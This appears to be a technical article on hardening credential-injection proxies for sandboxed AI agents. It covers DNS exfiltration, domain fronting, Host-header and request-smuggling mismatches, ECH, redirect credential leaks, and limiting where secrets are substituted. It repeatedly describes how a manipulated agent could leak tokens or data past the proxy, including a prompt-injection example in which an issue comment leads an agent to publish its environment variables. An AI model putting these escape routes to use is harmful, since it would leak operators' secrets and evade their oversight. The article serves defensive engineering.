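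Nous Research applies its list of blocked address ranges even to hosts on the allowlist, so a permitted host name can't resolve to an internal address. However, the operator can't exempt a single host from the list. Removing 10.0.0.0/8 to reach one internal issue tracker would let every permitted host name resolve to addresses in that range. A safer design would put the exception in the tracker's own rule, allowing its host name to resolve to 10.0.0.5.

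### Retries, IPv6 and a second proxy

A proxy that follows the procedure on its first attempt can still lose the protection on a retry. Many HTTP libraries retry failed connections automatically, and a retry may include a new DNS lookup. An attacker can trigger a retry by refusing the first connection, which is also how attackers made Internet Explorer 7 abandon its pinned address. The proxy should either retry only with addresses it has already checked or restart the procedure. A reused connection skips the lookup and needs its own checks.

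IPv6 can cause the same problem even when nothing fails. To connect faster, many clients try IPv6 and IPv4 at almost the same time and keep whichever connection succeeds first. If the proxy has checked only the A records and the library requests AAAA records itself, the library may send the token to an unchecked address. nr-vault checks both kinds of record and pins all the addresses, so curl can safely choose between them. A proxy on a network without IPv6 can turn IPv6 off in the library.

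The address check may have no effect if the credential proxy sends its traffic through another proxy, such as a company's web gateway. The credential proxy sends the gateway a CONNECT request for api.github.com, and the gateway looks up the name. Traffic can be routed this way by accident, because many HTTP libraries take proxy settings from environment variables. The credential proxy should ignore those variables unless the operator has deliberately configured a gateway.

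If connections must go through the gateway, the credential proxy can ask it to connect to the checked IP address. Some gateways accept only names, in which case the gateway has to do the address check. Certificate verification still works through a gateway that only copies bytes, because the TLS connection runs all the way to GitHub. If the gateway decrypts traffic for inspection, it can read the token, and the credential proxy has to trust the gateway's private certificate authority to connect. The operator should then exempt api.github.com from inspection or accept that the gateway also holds the secret.

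### DNS as a way out

An agent can also send data out through DNS, without making an HTTP request. Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes this flaw in Docker Sandboxes from version 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0. The product applied its allowlist to HTTP and HTTPS, but its DNS server forwarded queries for any name. A program in the sandbox could put data in the labels of a name under attacker.example and look up that name. The query would travel through ordinary resolvers to the attacker's authoritative server, which could record the name. The data would get out even if the sandbox blocked the later connection.

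A DNS label can hold 63 characters, so a 40-character GitHub token would fit in one query. A full-length name carries about 145 bytes of encoded data, so sending a megabyte takes roughly 7,000 queries. Docker rated the flaw's severity at 5.7 out of 10. Behind a credential proxy, the agent has no real token to send this way unless a service has included one in a response, but it can still send source code and private files.

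The simplest defence is to give the sandbox no outside DNS. A client that uses a CONNECT proxy sends the proxy a name, so it doesn't need to look up the address. Some programs do a lookup anyway, and Gondolin can give them made-up addresses because it does the real lookup outside the sandbox. microsandbox's *DNS* describes checking each query against the network policy before answering it. OpenSandbox redirects all traffic on port 53, the usual DNS port, to a filter that reports forbidden names as nonexistent. DNS can also run over HTTPS on port 443, so the allowlist shouldn't include public resolvers that offer it.

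The proxy can reopen this route if it looks up names before checking its rules. An agent could put data in the host name of a CONNECT request, and the proxy's lookup would deliver it to the attacker even if the proxy then refused the connection. Checking the rules first prevents this when they list exact hosts. With a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, the agent can still choose the first label, but the query goes to the DNS servers for example.com. A proxy that lets the agent visit any website can't close the route, because it has to look up whatever name the agent supplies.

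## Making the TLS name and the HTTP host agree

A proxy can connect to the server it approved and still send the token to the wrong website, because one server often handles requests for thousands of unrelated websites. The server uses a host name inside the request to choose the site. A request can name its destination in up to five places.

| Place | Who sets it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| CONNECT target | the agent's client | the proxy |
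| SNI | the agent's client on its side, the proxy on the upstream side | the proxy, then the upstream, to choose a certificate |
| certificate | the proxy on the agent's side, the upstream's owner on the other | the agent's client, then the proxy |
| full URL in the request line | the agent's client, if it sends one | the proxy, and the upstream if the proxy copies it |
| Host header or `:authority` | the agent's client, unless the proxy rewrites it | the proxy, then the upstream, to choose a website |

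In an ordinary request, the TLS name and the HTTP host agree, although the certificate may also list other names. A secret can leak when the proxy checks one name and a later program uses a different one.

### Domain fronting

In 2015, Fifield, Lan and colleagues described domain fronting, the best-known use of such a mismatch, as a way to reach websites that a government blocks. The client puts a permitted name in the DNS query and the SNI, which a censor can read, and the forbidden name in the Host header, which TLS encrypts.

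This works when both sites use the same content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers answer requests for many websites. The CDN's server uses the SNI to choose a certificate, decrypts the request, and forwards it to whichever customer the Host header names, so the permitted site never receives anything. In the paper's demonstration, a connection to www.google.com with maps.google.com in the Host header returned Google Maps.

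CDNs generally forward requests only to their customers, so anyone who wants to receive fronted requests needs an account. That isn't much of an obstacle. In 2015, most of the services in the paper's survey charged 10 to 20 cents per gigabyte, and Cloudflare had a free plan.

### Two proxies that leak

A credential proxy decrypts the request, so unlike a censor it can read every destination name, including the HTTP host. But it can still leak the token if it checks the wrong name. If GitHub served api.github.com through a CDN that the owner of attacker.example also used, a manipulated agent would choose the TLS name and HTTP host according to which one the proxy checks.

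| | Proxy that approves by SNI | Proxy that approves by Host |
|---|---|---|
| CONNECT target and SNI | api.github.com | attacker.example |
| Host header | attacker.example | api.github.com |
| Certificate the proxy verifies | api.github.com | attacker.example |
| Who receives the token | the attacker, through the CDN | the attacker, directly |

A proxy that approves connections by SNI finds a permitted name, connects to the CDN and verifies a genuine certificate for api.github.com. It then substitutes the token and forwards the agent's Host header unchanged. The CDN routes the request by that header, so the token goes to the attacker. The address and certificate checks both worked, because the connection went to the right server.

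The proxy that approves requests by Host would leak the token even without a CDN. It finds api.github.com in the Host header, substitutes the token, and sends the request to attacker.example, the destination in the CONNECT line. Certificate verification doesn't help, because the proxy checks the certificate against attacker.example. A transparent proxy has the same fault if it connects to an address the agent chose and copies the agent's SNI.

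An operator could find out whether GitHub's API shares a CDN today, but a service can move behind one without telling its users.

### What the CDNs check

CDNs have their own reasons to stop domain fronting, since malware uses it to hide its traffic. Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas (2023), in *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting*, tested 30 CDNs and found that 22 still allowed it, including Akamai and Fastly. For each test they chose two unrelated websites on the same CDN, a front and a target, and requested one of the target's files in three ways:

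1. with the target's name in both the SNI and the Host header, to get a reference copy
2. with the front's name in the SNI and the target's in the Host header
3. with the front's name in both, to make sure the front didn't have the file too

Fronting worked if the mismatched request returned the reference copy and the front didn't have the file.

*Domain Decoupling Attack* (2026) still cites that count, but the count is out of date for at least one provider, Fastly, which now documents a check. Four providers' manuals show that current checks vary: AWS's *Use custom URLs by adding alternate domain names (CNAMEs)*, Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, Fastly's *TLS service options* and STACKIT's *Ensure RFC-compliant API requests to your SKE cluster*.

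| Provider | What has to match | A mismatch that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (CloudFront) | the account that owns the certificate and the account that owns the requested site | two names in one account |
| Microsoft (Azure Front Door) | the subscriptions that hold the two names | two names in one subscription, if its routes include both |
| Fastly | the Host header and a name on the certificate | another name on the same certificate |
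| STACKIT (Kubernetes clusters) | the SNI and the Host header | none |

AWS, Microsoft and STACKIT reject a forbidden mismatch with status 421 (Misdirected Request). Azure began blocking mismatches for new resources in November 2022 and for existing domains in January 2024. According to Microsoft's *General availability* (2023), the company added the exception for a shared subscription in September 2023, partly because of customer feedback.

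Google's current policy is harder to establish, because the two reports cited here date from 2018 and are too old to rely on. The Tor Project's *Domain fronting to App Engine stopped working* (2018) reported that in April 2018 Google's servers were rejecting a Host header that the certificate didn't cover. But a participant in a mailing-list thread, *Domain fronting to App Engine has stopped working* (2018), reported that fronting still worked between Google's own sites and between customers of Google Cloud.

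A proxy operator shouldn't depend on the CDN to reject requests whose TLS name and HTTP host differ. A company that hosts online shops might keep all its customers' domains in one AWS account, and CloudFront would then allow a request with one shop's domain as the TLS name and another's as the HTTP host.

A client can also defeat a check that compares the SNI with the Host header by omitting the SNI. Fifield and colleagues found in 2015 that Fastly and Cloudflare rejected mismatches but accepted any customer's name in the Host header if the client sent no SNI. MITRE's *Proxy* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, still lists this technique. A credential proxy should therefore treat a missing SNI as a mismatch.

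The wrong company can answer even when the TLS name and the HTTP host match. *Domain Decoupling Attack* mentions domain borrowing, in which the SNI and the Host header agree but the attacker has exploited a CDN's weak checks on who owns a domain. AWS guards against this by requiring a customer to supply a valid certificate for a domain before adding it. The binding rule also helps, because a borrowed name is useful to the attacker only if a rule permits it.

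### Conflicting Host headers

A single request can also contain several host names at the HTTP level. The current HTTP/1.1 standard, RFC 9112, requires a server to return status 400 if the Host header is missing, repeated or invalid. *MULTIPLE-HOST-COMMA*, a page from a set of server tests, applies this rule to a single Host header with two names separated by a comma.

Many programs have not followed the rule. Jiang (2016) told the IETF's HTTP working group that he and his colleagues had found vulnerabilities by sending ambiguous requests through chains of HTTP programs. The work became known as Host of Troubles. The ambiguity came from three features, which an attacker could combine:

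- **Repeated headers.** If a request has two Host headers, one program may use the first and the next program the second.
- **Stray spaces.** A program may ignore a Host header with a space in front of it. PortSwigger's *How to identify and exploit HTTP Host header vulnerabilities* explains that some servers instead treat the line as a continuation of the header above.
- **A full URL in the request line.** The URL can name one host and the Host header another. RFC 9112 requires a proxy to ignore the Host header in this case and write a new one from the URL, but a program may not do so.

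A request with two Host headers can recreate domain fronting against a credential proxy. If the SNI and the first Host header are api.github.com but the second Host header is attacker.example, a proxy that ignores the second header approves the request and injects the token. If the CDN uses the second header, it sends the token to attacker.example.

Jiang thought the standard at the time was clear but that its rules were scattered and easy to miss. Another participant disagreed, arguing that Host follows the same parsing rules as every other header, which any implementer has to know anyway. Jiang replied that other headers probably had similar ambiguities, which his team hadn't studied.

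The web host Heroku responded by changing its router to refuse requests with more than one host entry, starting on 7 November 2016 (*Multiple host headers forbidden in requests to prevent 'Host of Troubles' vulnerability*, 2016). A credential proxy should do the same. It should also remove `X-Forwarded-Host`, a header that proxies use to pass on the host the client originally requested, because some applications give it priority over the Host header. Azure Front Door replaces any client-supplied value with its own.

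### A second request behind the first

A proxy might also miss an entire request. HTTP/1.1 sends requests one after another as text, so the receiver has to work out where each one ends. The `Content-Length` header gives the size of the body in bytes. `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` means the body arrives in pieces, each with its own length.

If a request has both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers, the proxy may use one to determine where the body ends while the upstream server uses the other. The proxy then approves what it parses as one request with a long body, while the upstream server parses a short request followed by a second one that the proxy never checked. Attackers cause this mismatch in a technique called request smuggling.

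The hidden request has its own method, path and Host header. If the proxy replaces placeholders wherever they appear in a body, it can put the real token into the hidden request. The agent could then use the token for a DELETE that the rule forbids, or have a CDN deliver it to another customer. The risk is greater when several agents share an upstream connection, because an incomplete hidden request can absorb the beginning of the next agent's request, including its Authorization header.

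The proxy should refuse a request that has both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers, conflicting Content-Length values, or a transfer encoding the proxy doesn't recognize. It should then set the length of the outgoing body itself instead of copying the agent's length headers.

HTTP/2 avoids most of this ambiguity by dividing a connection into frames with explicit lengths. But a request may not stay in HTTP/2 all the way to the server. Azure Front Door accepts HTTP/2 from clients but uses HTTP/1.1 to reach its customers' servers, so it converts the headers back to text after the request has left the proxy. The proxy should reject line breaks in HTTP/2 header values, since a careless conversion could turn them into new headers or even a new request.

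### Reused connections

Some mismatches are legitimate. According to the Apache web server documentation quoted in cPanel's *421 Misdirected Request*, a browser using HTTP/2 may reuse an open connection for another site if the certificate covers both. The SNI then names the original site, and `:authority` names the new one. AWS calls this mismatch normal and expected.

A server that can't answer for the new name should return 421. The client may then retry over a different connection, as MDN's *421 Misdirected Request* explains. Red Hat's *HTTP/2.0 and SNI causing incorrect responses* describes how applications that share a certificate receive each other's requests when the server doesn't return 421.

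A credential proxy has to check every request. If it checks only the CONNECT line, an agent can open a tunnel to api.github.com, send one permitted request, and then send others that name a different host or use a forbidden method. The proxy can avoid most accidental mismatches by putting only one name on the certificate it generates for the agent, because the client then normally won't reuse the connection for another site.

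When the names don't match, 421 is a better response than 403 because a well-behaved client will open a new tunnel, and the proxy can check the new name from the start. Some clients can't handle a 421, however. STACKIT warns that programs that send `localhost` in the Host header when they connect to a cluster will fail.

To save time, HTTP libraries keep open connections in a pool and choose one for each new request. The proxy's library should choose upstream connections by scheme, approved host name and port, never by IP address alone.

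Suppose the agent visits attacker.example, which is on the allowlist, and the proxy keeps that connection open. Someone then forges the DNS answer for api.github.com so that it gives the same address. If the proxy pools connections by address, it reuses the open connection, which passed a certificate check only for attacker.example, and sends the GitHub token over it. On a new connection, the certificate check for api.github.com would have failed, and the proxy would not have sent the token.

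The pool should also keep connections with different TLS settings apart, so that the proxy never reuses a connection opened without certificate verification for a rule that requires verification. Giving each agent its own connections limits the damage from request smuggling. If the upstream returns 421, the proxy should open a new connection to the same approved name and repeat the checks.

### Encrypted Client Hello

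In permissive mode, fnox's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic for hosts without a rule. It has only the CONNECT target and the SNI for that traffic, so it can't detect domain fronting. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which the IETF published as RFC 9849 in March 2026, hides the SNI too.

With ECH, the client prepares two versions of its opening TLS message. The inner version contains the real host name. The client encrypts this version with the provider's published key and places it inside the outer version, which contains a public name, usually one belonging to the provider. In the example from Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, an observer can tell that someone is visiting a site at Cloudflare, but not which site.

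A filter can't solve this by blocking every connection that contains the ECH extension. Rescorla and colleagues explain in the standard that a client may include a dummy extension even when it isn't using ECH, so that real uses don't stand out. Support is also spreading beyond browsers. Version 4.0 of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many programs use, includes ECH.

This weakens the allowlist, because an agent could use a permitted public name to send source code to another site at the same provider. It doesn't expose the token, because a proxy can't put a secret in a request it doesn't decrypt.

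A proxy that decrypts traffic but doesn't support ECH ignores the extension and answers with a certificate for the public name. The client won't send its request over that connection. If the client accepts the certificate, it can retry without ECH and put the real name in the SNI. Otherwise the connection fails.

A proxy that compares the CONNECT target with the SNI may refuse the first attempt, because the SNI contains the public name. The operator can avoid this problem by turning ECH off in the agent's environment. Clients usually get the provider's key through DNS, so blocking outside DNS also stops most uses of ECH, though a manipulated agent could supply a key obtained another way.

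### Enforcing one name

Let c be the host in the CONNECT line, s the SNI, h the host in the HTTP request and r the host in the binding rule. The proxy may substitute the secret only if

c = s = h = r.

It compares the names in lower case and without the port. If a rule lists an IP address, the SNI should be absent, because TLS doesn't allow an address in that field. For a wildcard rule, r is the full name that matched.

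1. **When the tunnel opens,** compare the CONNECT target with the rules, then compare the SNI with the CONNECT target.
2. **For every request,** require exactly one host name. If the request has both `:authority` and a Host header, or a full URL as well, they must all agree.
3. **Use r for every outgoing name,** in the connection and its pool as well as in the Host header or `:authority`. Put only the path and query in the request line (or in the HTTP/2 `:path` field).
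4. **Refuse everything else.** Return 421 if the request names a different host and 400 if it is malformed, and log all the names it contained.

If the proxy skipped the comparison but still wrote every outgoing name from r, a mismatched request would go to api.github.com and the token would be safe. But the agent's client might treat the response as coming from another site, and the operator would miss a sign of manipulation. Comparing the names but copying the agent's headers would be riskier, because a single Host header that the proxy and the CDN parsed differently would be enough to leak the token.

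Inspecting proxies already make similar comparisons. Zscaler's *What is Domain Fronting?* describes a company web gateway that compares the SNI with the Host header for HTTPS requests and the URL with the Host header for plain HTTP requests.

In a deployment like Maiti's, where each service has a local address, there is no CONNECT line, and the agent's Host header may be only `localhost`. The proxy therefore can't require the agent's names to match r. It has to choose r from the route the operator set up for that address and write the outgoing Host header itself.

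## Handling redirects

The checks so far protect a request on its way to one approved server. That server can answer with a redirect, a response that gives the client another URL to request. The URL is in the `Location` header and can name any host. Websites use redirects when a page moves, and OAuth uses one to send the browser to the redirect URI. With a credential proxy, the request to the new URL could carry the secret to a host that no rule permits.

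### What happens to the method and body

Five status codes send a client to another URL. They treat a GET request alike but differ on a POST.

| Status code | Method of the second request | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 301 (Moved Permanently) | usually GET, though the client may keep POST | dropped if the method becomes GET |
| 302 (Found) | usually GET, though the client may keep POST | dropped if the method becomes GET |
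| 303 (See Other) | GET | dropped |
| 307 (Temporary Redirect) | POST | sent again |
| 308 (Permanent Redirect) | POST | sent again |

According to RFC 9110, the main HTTP standard on the RFC Editor's site, 301 and 302 originally kept the method, but early clients disagreed about POST and most eventually switched to GET. The codes 307 and 308 came later, for servers that need the method to stay the same. (The standard's entry for 308 leaves out the ban on changing the method. One of its editors confirmed in the IETF's mail archive that this was a mistake.)

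If a 302 turns a permitted POST into a GET, the second request needs its own check against the methods in the binding rule. A 307 resends the body to the new host, so that host receives any private file in the body even if the client removes every credential.

RFC 9110 also lets a client follow a `Location` header when it doesn't recognize the exact status code, so a proxy that handles redirects specially should look for the header on every 3xx response. The header's value can be a partial URL, which the client completes from the URL it just requested. For example, `/user/` stays on the same host, but `//attacker.example/` keeps only the scheme and changes the host, so a proxy can't assume that every value starting with a slash is local.

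### Which program follows the redirect

The proxy can follow a redirect itself or return it to the agent's client. Suppose api.github.com had an open redirect, and a manipulated agent used it to name attacker.example. In both designs the agent sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks it and substitutes the real token, and GitHub's server answers:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://attacker.example/
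```

If the proxy follows the redirect, its HTTP library builds the second request from the first, which contains the real token. The proxy checked the binding rule before it called the library, and the library has no access to the rule. The token therefore goes to attacker.example unless the library removes the header containing it. The agent then gets the attacker's response as though it came from api.github.com.

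If the proxy returns the redirect, the agent's client builds the second request from its own copy of the first, which contains the placeholder. The client asks the proxy for a tunnel to attacker.example, and the proxy applies its usual rules. It either refuses the request or forwards it with the placeholder unchanged, so the attacker doesn't get the token.

Returning the redirect is the better default, because the agent's client then can't expose the token even if it mishandles headers. Returning the redirect also reapplies the path rule when the host stays the same. For example, GitHub's API redirects requests for a renamed repository to a path under `/repositories/`, which falls outside a rule for `/repos/example/**`. The agent's request then fails until the operator updates the repository's name or widens the rule.

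A programmer can accidentally build a proxy that follows redirects itself, since many HTTP libraries, including Python's requests, follow them by default. To check for this, an operator can turn off redirects in the agent's client and request a URL known to redirect. If the client receives the final page instead of a 3xx response, the proxy followed the redirect.

Gondolin's threat model includes malicious redirects from remote servers, so Gondolin turns off the library's automatic redirect following and checks each new target against its policy before fetching it. Gondolin's *Network Stack* describes the same check, but neither document specifies whether a secret substituted into the request to the first host is still in the request to the second. If both hosts are allowed, an allowlist check alone would let a redirect from api.github.com carry the GitHub token to api.linear.app, so the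 proxy has to check at every hop whether the secret is permitted for that destination.

Redirects can also lead to a permitted host. If an agent fetches a picture from attacker.example and the server redirects it to api.github.com, a proxy that uses overwriting will attach the token to a URL that the attacker chose. If the redirect is a 307, the agent's POST to attacker.example becomes an authenticated POST to GitHub. The attacker doesn't receive the token, and a manipulated agent could have made the same request directly, so the redirect matters mostly when the agent has only followed a link. Substitution usually avoids the problem, because the agent had no reason to include the GitHub placeholder in the first request.

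In a deployment like Maiti's, where the agent contacts each service through a local address, the proxy has to edit some redirects before returning them. If api.anthropic.com redirects to another of its own paths with a full URL, the agent's client will try to contact that host directly, without a key. The proxy should replace the service's scheme, host and port in such redirects with the local address and leave redirects to other targets unchanged.

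### How HTTP clients leaked credentials

RFC 9110's guidance on redirects is fairly weak. When following a redirect, a client should remove `Authorization` and `Cookie` headers that it generated automatically, but need only "consider removing" those that the calling program supplied. A token that a proxy injects falls into the second group, because the proxy is the program that calls the HTTP library.

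curl's *HTTP authentication leak in redirects* (2018) reports that curl used to send the caller's custom headers to every host in a chain of redirects, and that this fault was already in the first version on record. Since version 7.58.0, curl sends a custom `Authorization` header only to the original host, unless the user passes `--location-trusted`.

That fix relied on a faulty comparison of hosts. curl's *Credential leak on redirect* (2022) explains that the "same host check", dating from July 2000, ignored the port and didn't work when the protocol changed. curl could therefore send a user name and password meant for port 443 to a different program on the same machine. curl's *Auth/cookie leak on redirect* (2022) describes the same error for custom headers and calls the 2018 fix incomplete. Version 7.83.0 compares the host, port and protocol.

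Python's requests library had a similar flaw. After a redirect from HTTPS to HTTP on the same host, it sent the `Authorization` header unencrypted (Red Hat, *CVE-2018-18074*). Merry (2018), in *Strip Authorization header whenever root URL changes*, fixed this by comparing more than the host name. CentOS's *CVE-2018-18074.patch* keeps the header when a redirect goes from HTTP to HTTPS on the standard ports, to avoid breaking older programs. This does little harm, since the first request has already exposed the header. Developers still overlook downgrades to HTTP. OSV's *CVE-2026-49949* (2026) reports one in CodexBar, an app that tracks the use of AI coding services.

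Several flaws from 2026 involve credentials in other headers, such as the `x-api-key` header that Anthropic's API uses. NVD's *CVE-2026-40895* describes how the JavaScript library follow-redirects removed `Authorization`, `Proxy-Authorization` and `Cookie` when the domain changed but forwarded headers such as `X-API-Key`. The popular HTTP client axios uses this library, so GCVE's *GHSA-R4Q5-VMMM-2653* (2026) lists axios users as affected too. Another JavaScript client, urllib, removed no headers. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55553* compares it with six other clients on the same redirect, and only urllib forwarded all six credential headers in the test.

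The fix for urllib removes those six headers by name. A list of names will always be incomplete, because any service can invent a header. OpenClaw, an AI agent framework, had the same problem with a list of four. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32913* (2026) includes `Private-Token` among the headers OpenClaw leaked, and urllib's list doesn't contain that name either. When a redirect leads to another origin, OpenClaw now keeps only headers known to be harmless, such as those that list the formats the client accepts, so it removes new authentication headers by default.

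Some clients removed a credential and later put it back. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) gives this sequence for the Go language's standard HTTP client:

1. The client sends a request with an `Authorization` header to a.com.
2. a.com redirects to b.com/1, and the client correctly leaves the header out.
3. b.com redirects to b.com/2. The domain hasn't changed since the previous hop, so the client restores the header and sends it to b.com.

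An attacker who controls b.com can easily add the extra redirect. The Go developers fixed this by making the removal last for the rest of the redirect chain. A test with a single redirect would not have revealed the bug.

A client can also restore credentials from somewhere other than the previous request. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7017* (2026), the Perl client HTTP::Tiny re-added the caller's original headers at every redirect without checking whether the origin had changed. The Java library AsyncHttpClient had a setting that removed the `Authorization` header, but GitLab's *GHSA-cmxv-58fp-fm3g* (2026) reports that the library carried the stored user name and password over to the redirected request and generated a new header from them.

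The protection may also cover only part of a library. Checkmarx's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor in urllib3* describes a Python library (unrelated to the JavaScript urllib) that removed sensitive headers in its ordinary interface but not in a low-level one for sending requests through a proxy. Developers of networking software are more likely than most to use the low-level interface.

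Current versions of curl, requests and Go all remove `Authorization` when a redirect leads to an unrelated host, but they define "unrelated" differently. For example, Go's client still sends the header to subdomains of the original host, which an exact binding rule would forbid. A proxy that follows redirects therefore can't rely on its library's rules, even if the library is fully patched. Unlike the library, the proxy can identify which value in the request is secret and where the operator permits it to go.

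### When the secret is in the URL

Removing headers doesn't help if the proxy put the secret into the query string, as some services require. Suppose an agent requests `/geocode?q=Paris&key=PLACEHOLDER` from maps.example.com, and the proxy substitutes the real key. The server prefers a slash after `geocode`, so it redirects to the corrected address and copies the query string unchanged:

```
Location: /geocode/?q=Paris&key=REAL_KEY
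```

This is ordinary server behaviour, and it breaks the otherwise safer design. If the proxy returns the response unchanged, the agent can read the key and send it to any host it can reach. The proxy won't stop this, because it checks outgoing requests only for placeholders. If the redirect points to another host, the agent's client may follow it and send the key there automatically.

If a proxy follows redirects itself, the redirect response doesn't reach the agent, but the proxy sends the key to another host if the redirect URL points to one. If the key is in the original URL, the proxy can also leak it through the `Referer` header, which some clients set to the previous page's address. RFC 9110 lists `Referer` among the headers to remove or replace when following a redirect.

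Before using or returning a `Location` header, the proxy should replace any secret in it with the placeholder. fnox does this when a response echoes a secret, and for query strings it looks for both the raw and percent-encoded forms. Restoring the placeholder is better than deleting the secret because the redirect still works. The client requests the new address with the placeholder, the proxy checks the rule, and the server receives the real secret.

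The body needs the same treatment because the key can appear there too. RFC 9110 notes that a redirect usually comes with a short page that links to the new address. A server may also nest the old URL inside a new one, for example when it sends a client to a sign-in page and records where to return afterwards. The key is then encoded a second time, so a search for the first two forms can miss it.

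Keeping the secret out of the URL is safer. fnox's manual recommends a header wherever the service accepts one, and Gondolin's *Secrets Handling* describes query substitution as an option that is off by default. Gondolin also doesn't rewrite response content, so an operator who turns the option on can't rely on it to scrub the secret from responses.

### If the proxy has to follow

Sometimes it makes sense for a proxy to follow redirects itself, for instance when the agent's software can't. This is safe if the proxy treats each redirect as a new request from the agent.

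1. Turn off automatic following in the HTTP library, and keep the agent's original request with the placeholder still in it.
2. Complete the `Location` value from the URL of the latest request, put placeholders back in place of any secrets, and parse the result with the proxy's own strict parser.
3. Change the method and drop the body if the status code calls for it. Don't send a body to a new origin without a rule that permits it.
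4. Build the next request from the copy with the placeholder. If the scheme, host or port has changed at any point in the chain, keep only headers known to be harmless.
5. Run every check again, including the binding rule, the address check and certificate verification. Substitute a secret only if the placeholder is still in the request and the rule permits the new destination.
6. Stop after a few hops. RFC 9110 asks clients to detect loops, and an early version of the standard recommended a maximum of five redirects.

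In the fourth step, if a redirect chain returns to the original host, the copy must not get its headers back, because that would repeat Go's error in a milder form. An overwriting proxy has no placeholder to look for in the fifth step, so it should stop adding secrets once a chain has left the original host.

### Downloads from signed URLs

Some redirects to other hosts are legitimate, and a proxy that refused them all would break common tasks. When an agent downloads the output of an automated build from GitHub, api.github.com checks the token and then redirects to a storage service that holds the file. The new URL contains a signature, and the storage service accepts that in place of the token. In simplified form,

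signature = HMAC(k, method, host, path, expiry time),

where HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key k. The storage service can verify the signature, so it knows that the URL came from someone entitled to grant access and that nobody has altered the path or the expiry time. GitHub's link to a build's output expires after one minute.

The second request therefore doesn't need the GitHub token, and including it can make the download fail. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, rejects a request that has both a signature in the URL and an `Authorization` header. The proxy must also leave the signed URL unchanged, since normalizing the path or query could invalidate the signature.

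The operator can permit these downloads by putting the storage host on the allowlist without giving it a binding rule. In fnox, adding `*.githubusercontent.com` to `allow_domains` covers many of GitHub's downloads. The agent's client follows the redirect, and the proxy adds no secret. But fnox neither inspects nor logs traffic to these hosts, so the operator has no record of what the agent fetched.

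The agent can read the signed URL, which is a limited credential. Anyone who has the URL can download that file until the URL expires. Letting the agent read it adds little risk, because an agent that can fetch the file can also send its contents elsewhere.

Allowing a whole storage provider is riskier, because a manipulated agent could upload source code to an attacker's account there. A proxy that decrypts this traffic could make a narrower exception. When a permitted API redirects to a storage host, the proxy would record the exact URL and allow one GET request to it within the next minute. It would send no secret with that request and would still apply all the usual address checks. The operator should limit this exception to APIs and storage hosts chosen in advance. Otherwise, an open redirect on a permitted API would let the agent reach attacker.example once for every redirect, with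 stolen data in the URL.

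## Limiting the parts of a request that may carry the secret

A token sent only to api.github.com can still leak, because GitHub publishes some of what it receives. If the proxy sends a token in the text of an issue in a public repository, anyone can read it.

### A token published in an issue

Suppose the GitHub agent works on `example/app`, a public repository, and reads a comment that asks it to open an issue listing its environment variables. The agent complies and sends this request:

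```
POST /repos/example/app/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 63

{"title": "Build settings", "body": "GITHUB_TOKEN=PLACEHOLDER"}
```

If the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, the token becomes public in four steps.

1. The proxy compares the scheme, host, port, method and path with the binding rule. They all match, because the operator wants the agent to open issues in this repository.
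2. The proxy replaces both copies of the placeholder. GitHub needs the one in the header, but the other is part of the issue's text.
3. GitHub accepts the token in the header and creates the issue, with the token in its text.
4. The attacker reads the issue. GitHub may also have emailed the text to people who follow the repository, so deleting the issue doesn't undo the leak.

Scrubbing the response can hide the token from the agent, but anyone who opens the issue in a browser can still see it.

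The `header` line of the sample rule in fnox's manual prevents this by making the proxy replace the placeholder only in the Authorization header. GitHub still creates the issue, but its text contains the placeholder instead of the secret.

The proof of concept in *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, by joe-b-security, doesn't limit which parts of a request may carry a secret. It binds each secret to a domain and replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, so the proxy doesn't need separate rules for how each API accepts credentials. The post lists path and method restrictions as future work, but those wouldn't stop a secret from being posted in a public issue, because that request's path and method are legitimate. The post's four test runs covered a normal request, a forbidden host, a direct connection and a read of the secrets file, but none put the placeholder in the body of a permitted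 request.

### Where services expect a secret

Most services accept a secret in a header, but some require it elsewhere. For each location, the table lists a service that uses it, a leak that a loose rule would allow, and the narrowest rule that still works.

| Location | Service | Possible leak | Narrowest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| named header | GitHub's API, in `Authorization` | the agent uses another header, which the service stores and shows to others | one header name and a fixed form, such as `Bearer` and the placeholder |
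| Basic authentication | Git, when it pushes to GitHub over HTTPS | the agent puts the secret in the user name, which an error message may repeat | the password only, with a fixed user name |
| query | YouTube's Data API, in `key` | the agent puts the secret in a text parameter | one named parameter |
| path | Telegram's bot API, in `/bot<token>/` | the agent creates a public file with the secret as its name | one segment of a fixed path |
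| body | an OAuth token endpoint, in `client_secret` | the agent puts the secret in text that the service publishes | one form field, on that endpoint's exact path |
| WebSocket message | Home Assistant, in `access_token` | the agent sends the secret again in a later message | one field of the authentication message |

**Headers.** Restricting substitution to headers prevents the public issue but is less strict than naming one header. Docker's *sbx secret set-custom* describes replacement "in the request headers", and Novita AI limits substitution to the header values of HTTPS requests. The header's name matters for Google Cloud Storage, which accepts a bearer token in `Authorization` but also stores headers that start with `x-goog-meta-` alongside an uploaded file. If the file is public, anyone who downloads it can read those headers too.

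**Queries and paths.** A secret in a URL can end up in server logs, error pages and redirects. Telegram's API still requires the bot token in the URL path, because it has no header for it. Its `sendMessage` method accepts the message text in the query or the body, so a rule that allows the secret anywhere in the request would let the agent post the token to a chat. Limiting the rule to the path prevents that.

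The proxy also has to encode the secret for its new position. *feat(sandbox): extend L7 credential injection*, a GitHub issue for NVIDIA's agent sandbox OpenShell, proposes rejecting or escaping path secrets that contain `../`, a null byte, `?` or `#`, since any of these could change which resource the request names. It also raises the question of whether to check the path before or after substitution. Checking afterwards exposes the secret to the policy engine and its logs, so the issue recommends removing the secret from the log output. Checking beforehand, with the placeholder still in the path, avoids that exposure and is safe if the proxy never inserts a secret that could add a path segment.

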